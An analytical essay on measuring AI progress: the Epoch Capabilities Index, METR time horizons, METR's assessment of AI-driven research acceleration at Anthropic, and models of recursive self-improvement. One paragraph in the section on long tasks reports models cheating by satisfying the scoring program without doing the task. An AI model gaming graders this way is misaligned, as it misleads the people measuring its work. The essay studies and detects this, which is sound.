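A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an old model scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 40 on a medium one, while a new model scores 80 on the medium test and 20 on a hard one. The medium test links the two models. If all the slopes are 1, the new model is about 1.8 units more capable, and the formula predicts that it would score 98 per cent on the easy test, which it never took. The ECI links models in this way using 41 benchmarks.

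By convention, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, which has no maximum. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 (90 per cent interval 133.0 to 138.0), and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 (145.3 to 148.5). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The latest record, reported on 11 November, is 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A line rising 14 points a year from o3's score would have reached about 169 by then, so the record was roughly four months ahead of it. The comparison is rough because Epoch has been changing how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

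The ECI and the 80 per cent horizon give similar speeds. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in METR's sample, each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

### The speed-up of 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizon grew about 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

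The main explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and the models then use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI progress. Progress had clearly sped up on three of them, and for those three the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

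OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the ECI. This gap may not matter much, because Epoch AI estimates a single date for the change in pace and acknowledges that a real acceleration could be more gradual.

A new training method explains a one-off jump more easily than a faster trend. But companies spent little on reinforcement learning at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The figures from November 2026 do not show a slowdown yet.

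OpenAI has published data that fit this account, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Perplexity has improved again since GPT-5.3, which may help explain why progress hasn't slowed. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

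Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Steady growth in computing power would produce a straight line on the ECI, so it can explain fast progress but not a change in the pace of progress. Spending could explain such a change only if it grew faster than before or went to something more productive, as it did when companies moved money into reinforcement learning.

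AI probably contributed very little to the 2024 speed-up, since even in early 2025 nobody had firm evidence that it made engineering faster. The ECI therefore rose almost twice as fast while people were still doing nearly all the research, so an acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is improving AI. The speed-up also makes Christiano's method harder to use, because a forecaster who had carefully measured the human-driven rate in 2023 would have been wrong by a factor of almost two within a couple of years.

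METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a further speed-up after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts it at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index. Identifying the cause of the speed-up takes evidence from inside the company.

### Computing power and better algorithms

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, researchers compare how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency, threefold and tenfold. Their calibration implies that the ECI rises by 6.5 points times the natural logarithm of the growth factor in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). A threefold gain in efficiency therefore adds about 7 points a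 year, and a tenfold gain adds about 15.

The best score rises 14 points a year. Under the first estimate, better algorithms account for about half of that rise, and training compute would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year to account for the rest. Under the second estimate, algorithms account for more than the whole rise, which can't be right if computing power was also growing and raising the score. The two estimates probably use different definitions of efficiency, so a single conversion into ECI points can't be correct for both.

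Reasoning models make it even harder to separate gains due to computing power from gains due to better algorithms. They use extra computing power when they answer, so a comparison based only on training compute wrongly attributes some of the resulting gain to better algorithms. Companies also use computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so part of the gain from algorithms is itself due to computing power.

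A takeoff driven by software alone would start from the rate of progress that algorithms provide. If algorithms account for half of recent progress, the ECI would rise by about 7 points a year with a fixed stock of chips, before any speed-up from AI. The rise might be smaller if researchers couldn't expand their experiments.

### How little a short series can tell

Suppose a model's horizon doubles every four months, so that three doublings take 12 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, three take $4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.8$ months. Ten doublings take 40 months at the steady rate and about 26 at the accelerating one. The accelerating curve goes to infinity as it approaches 40 months, by which time the steady curve has risen about a thousandfold.

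After a year, however, the accelerating horizon is only about 30 per cent longer than the steady one. That difference would be undetectable in a single model, because the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate. The accelerating horizon is 2.3 times as long as the steady one after about 18 months and 6.5 times as long after two years. Fitting a trend to several models helps, but they all take the same tests, so a badly chosen set of tasks can bias the whole trend.

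*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on time horizons, suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for the faster rate came from only six models. For the longer period from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. This is good evidence about those six years, but it can't rule out a feedback loop that began later, and it is little help in predicting when growth will level off. The early part of a curve that eventually flattens looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings.

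### Few long tasks, cheating and real work

In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 times are estimates. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of five, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would still be correct. If it had overestimated only the long tasks, by a factor of two, the series would include an extra doubling that never happened.

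Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people.

As models complete most of the tasks, the horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly four doublings wide, and argues that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at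 80 per cent success, and that succeeding half the time is a low standard for real work. This is a fair criticism of how people read the chart, but METR has found very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success.

Cheating is another source of error, because a model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and people then review them and decide the scores. If better models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, the measured horizon will grow faster than ability does.

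METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different time horizons. The November update included tasks that need judgement, and the models did badly on them; METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more realistic test, based on the company's records of its own research. It reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon barely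 grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

That second result is shaky because it extends the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam also puts OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes after some adjustments, and Google's at about nine. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times too high. Naam is persuasive about the present level, but the speed of improvement is less clear. Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

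### No natural unit of capability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures ability in equal units, as degrees do for temperature. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better.

The table follows an invented model family whose horizon quadruples every year. The last column uses METR's curve with $\beta = 1$.

| Year | Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on four-hour tasks |
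|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 6 | 94% |

Progress is four times as fast each year as the year before when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and sharply slower in the third year when measured by success rate. As with Grace's chess programs, "twice as fast" is meaningful only on a stated scale. On the ECI, its meaning depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of curve.

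Takeoff speed avoids this problem in principle, because it is the time AI takes to get from one named ability to another and doesn't need a unit of capability. But someone has to choose the abilities that mark the start and end, and neither series is well suited to marking them. METR's horizon is based on how long people take to finish tasks, so it can't describe tasks that no person could finish. The ECI can keep rising past any human level, but *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that people don't fit easily on a single scale with AI, because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for models.

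## How to tell whether AI is causing the acceleration

By 2026 AI was doing part of the research behind new AI, so the latest growth rates may already include some feedback. Measuring that feedback requires an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without its own help, and the natural source is a period when AI added little to research. In 2017 Yudkowsky offered human-driven progress as a sign of how fast a takeoff might be. The record of that progress is also needed to tell how much recursive self-improvement (RSI), in the wide sense of any AI help, has changed the pace.

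A rise above the baseline isn't enough to show what caused it, though. Epoch AI linked the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, and anyone who had attributed it to AI's help with AI research would have inferred a strong feedback loop when there was hardly any feedback.

Combined growth can speed up even if each company grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index of the best model from any company can accelerate in the same way when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly.

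Even if capabilities keep improving at the same rate, AI could be doing a large share of the research. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that ideas get harder to find and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the pace. If so, progress would have slowed without AI. To measure AI's effect, we would need to know how far people would have got on their own in the same year. Nobody can observe that, and the old trend is only an estimate of it.

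### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most serious attempt so far to determine whether AI is causing the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, describes what Anthropic gave METR between 12 August and 29 October: data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of AI's effect on the work, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies do give it free access to their models.

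The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on it since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

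Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR calls very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the pace would be about 1.18, so AI makes progress about 60 per cent faster. With the same 80 per cent share, AI would make progress a little over 20 per cent faster if the pace had actually risen to 1.3, and would more than double it if the pace had risen to 3.

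Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Even the people who have seen it disagree, since METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence.

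ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He says the redactions protect commercially sensitive details of what drives the speed-up, which could help other companies go faster. This motive is believable, and the redactions are some evidence of a speed-up, since a company without one would have little to hide. They don't favour AI as the cause, because the redacted details could just as well describe a training technique that people devised.

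### Computing power, hiring and single breakthroughs

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the explanation, but it doesn't by itself rule out the computing power that companies use for experiments as a cause.

Hiring is an unlikely cause of the acceleration. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate, and she doubts that any number of new staff could have sped up the research this much. Ten people rarely do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person.

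A single breakthrough would normally raise scores once and leave the later slope unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show just that, with one step up at Claude Mythos and no other change. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Several results on a steeper line are decent evidence against a single jump. But they come from one company over a few months, and all of them may depend on the same new technique.

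METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. If the pace stayed about the same through the year while AI's share grew, the other causes must have weakened. That could happen, since new training methods do run out of easy gains, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

The baseline may also be too low. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. In an invented example, a company that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19 has a ratio of 1.9. But if 14 points a year was normal for the industry, the company is improving only about 1.4 times as fast as a typical leading company used to, and some of its gain comes from catching up. The public ECI provides some evidence for this explanation. A company that led the field and then made two years'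 progress in one would end up a year ahead of the old trend, but the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November was only about four months ahead. The comparison isn't decisive, because METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the two indexes may weight abilities differently.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. But the AECI mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could make the estimate too high.

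### Earlier estimates and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous, contains a threshold for AI that has dramatically accelerated progress. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. Applying this test therefore requires a record of how fast progress was when humans drove it.

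In the filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company already has. It is a close call because METR's central figure for the index is just under 2 and includes some acceleration that AI didn't cause, but the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause and covers expected as well as past progress. McCandlish says the company will soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

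Anthropic's earlier public statements suggested a smaller speed-up. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it left out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR now also thinks that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which is compatible with METR's figure. Mowshowitz also says that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Any value in METR's range except the very bottom would exceed that forecast.

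Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's AI research work Claude leads, but not how much faster that work goes. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led under 1 per cent of this work in February and 26 per cent in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI could lead hundreds of minor tasks without changing the pace of research, or double the pace while people led everything. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up so far comes from AI assisting people.

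In September, Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration and calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. These two claims should be judged separately. He may still be right that the acceleration isn't runaway, but the pace has doubled at one of the leading companies, which is a large acceleration and doesn't fit his reading of the trend.

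Naam's estimate of the loop's strength also looks too low. If he means something like the product in Cunningham and colleagues' test, which must reach 1, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 today. A loop that weak would eventually make software progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which requires a product of about 0.4 if all progress comes from software and about 0.55 if half of it does. These figures assume that the loop has already had its full effect. They don't undermine Naam's main conclusion, because 0.55 is still well below 1.

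### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the work

Research work is only one source of AI progress, so to explain an acceleration, it has to speed up by more than overall progress does. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures the progress between two models by effective compute, which counts extra computing power and better algorithms.

Let software supply a share $s$ of the growth in effective compute, and let training compute supply the rest at an unchanged rate. If total growth doubles, software has to provide its old share plus the whole of the increase. Its own growth must therefore rise by a factor of

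$$\frac{s+1}{s} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

This figure is 3 if software accounts for half of the growth and 2.5 if it accounts for two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour and experiments equal weight, so research input is the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. If experimental computing power follows its previous trend, speeding up progress 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess for the present uplift to about 10.

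That last adjustment is very sensitive to timing. Suppose, as an invented example, that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, software efficiency normally triples each year, and AI doubles that growth rate. At the start, the company needs 4 times as much labour as it would otherwise have had. After six months, its software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which makes the remaining improvements harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes 12 times as much labour. After a year, it takes 36 times as much.

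In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure. But her calculation gives 4, 12 or 36 depending on when AI's contribution began, so the match is weak evidence, because almost any answer from the staff would have fit.

A tenfold uplift is also a very bold claim. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where a company wouldn't mind losing all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that. Someone who shares his doubt, and so rejects a tenfold uplift, can conclude from Cotra's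 argument that either AI is causing less of the acceleration than METR believes, or the formula exaggerates how much labour a doubling requires.

### Trials, surveys and lines of code

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to find out whether AI makes people faster. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

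Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge their own speed. These developers overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.4, and correcting for the same error would reduce a reported twelvefold uplift to between eightfold and ninefold. Nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools improve. METR treats the polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

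METR then found that trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. In its later study (METR, 2026), one programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking taxis. Another admitted to withholding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. When people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understates the speed-up.

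Surveys don't have that problem, but they rely on unreliable self-reports. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median for speed was 3 times, which should be higher than the change in value because people use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Looking back, respondents put the change in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR doubts the size of these figures, but even at face value they are far below 10.

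Company records don't rely on anyone's opinion. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

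A simple formula shows the strength and weakness of Kwa's argument. If research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output. If half of that code is padding, useful code has increased only fourfold and output rises by only about 60 per cent. Kwa says colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

These methods measure different things, so a trial that finds a 20 per cent gain and a trend that has doubled needn't conflict. A trial isolates AI's effect by comparing the same task with and without it. But it misses the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, the agents they run in parallel, and the projects they would never have started alone. A break in a company's trend includes all of these, but we can't observe what Anthropic's trend, for example, would have been without AI.

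A company could partly test whether AI is causing the acceleration by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model for a few months and comparing how much they and the other teams improved the next system. Because the teams would still share ideas, those with the older model would benefit indirectly from the newer one, so the measured difference would be smaller than the true one. The experiment would still give better evidence about cause than another year of benchmark scores.

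### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from the doubled pace. She thinks it reasonable to expect that better AI will speed up researchers further, which will bring still better AI sooner. She writes that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside forecasters had predicted, including the team behind *AI 2027*.

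The time that future progress takes depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds, as an invented example (not Cotra's own model) shows. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after that takes about four, and ten years' worth of progress takes 17 months in total. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, the same progress takes five years.

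METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't distinguish between these cases, because one ratio between two periods doesn't show whether the pace kept rising within the later one. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, and it found no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in the finding about bottlenecks, since its view of them changed several times as it learned more. Even if there is no such bottleneck, progress could continue without getting faster.

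Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion to Cotra's. He thinks AI is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and possibly less than a year from full RSI, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. These forecasts support one another less than they seem to, because they draw on data from the same company over about the same year and each assumes that a recent rise will continue into the hardest part of the work. McCandlish notes METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

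Cotra is right that the doubling should move people towards shorter timelines, particularly anyone who had expected almost no speed-up this year. But to get from a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year, we must also assume that research uplift keeps growing as fast as it has recently and that returns to research don't fall much. Little published evidence tests either assumption.

### Measuring the feedback itself

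Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a way to test whether gains compound without relying on the slope of a benchmark. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates four quantities. The feedback strength $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The operational closure $\chi$ is the fraction of that potential gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the delay $\tau$ is the time before a gain comes back as better research. Improvements amplify one another when

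$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1.$$

In the basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing this ratio. They also can't make amplification arbitrarily fast, because a small lead can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ per cycle.

Burtsev ran the model from the same starting ability with different feedback strengths. He set the baseline so that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take 24 years without feedback, and placed the levels for AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on the scale.

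| Feedback strength a | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $a$ or $\sigma$. But they show that feedback can shorten a takeoff far more than it brings forward its start. At a feedback strength of 0.5, the system never crosses the threshold, yet superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier. In the stronger cases, the system crosses the threshold and later falls back below it as improvements within the same research approach become harder to find, though a new approach could start the process again.

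Anthropic's staff reported about twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which would suggest strong feedback if their answers were reliable. The company's code output rose eightfold while its pace of progress doubled, which suggests that much of the gain in code doesn't translate into better models. Closure can be high even when people stay involved, provided they check and use AI's work efficiently.

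The three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another, so the cycle may be short. But their development may have overlapped, in which case one model would have helped develop only a later successor. The hardening rate is the biggest unknown. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that others would need to judge this for themselves.

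Burtsev also extends the model to several companies that learn from each other. Each company can be below the threshold on its own while the group is above it, because an improvement at one raises productivity at the next, and this eventually leads to higher productivity at the first. If Anthropic's redactions keep its methods from spreading, they weaken this wider loop. METR can't measure the loop by assessing one company and would need similar access to Anthropic's competitors.
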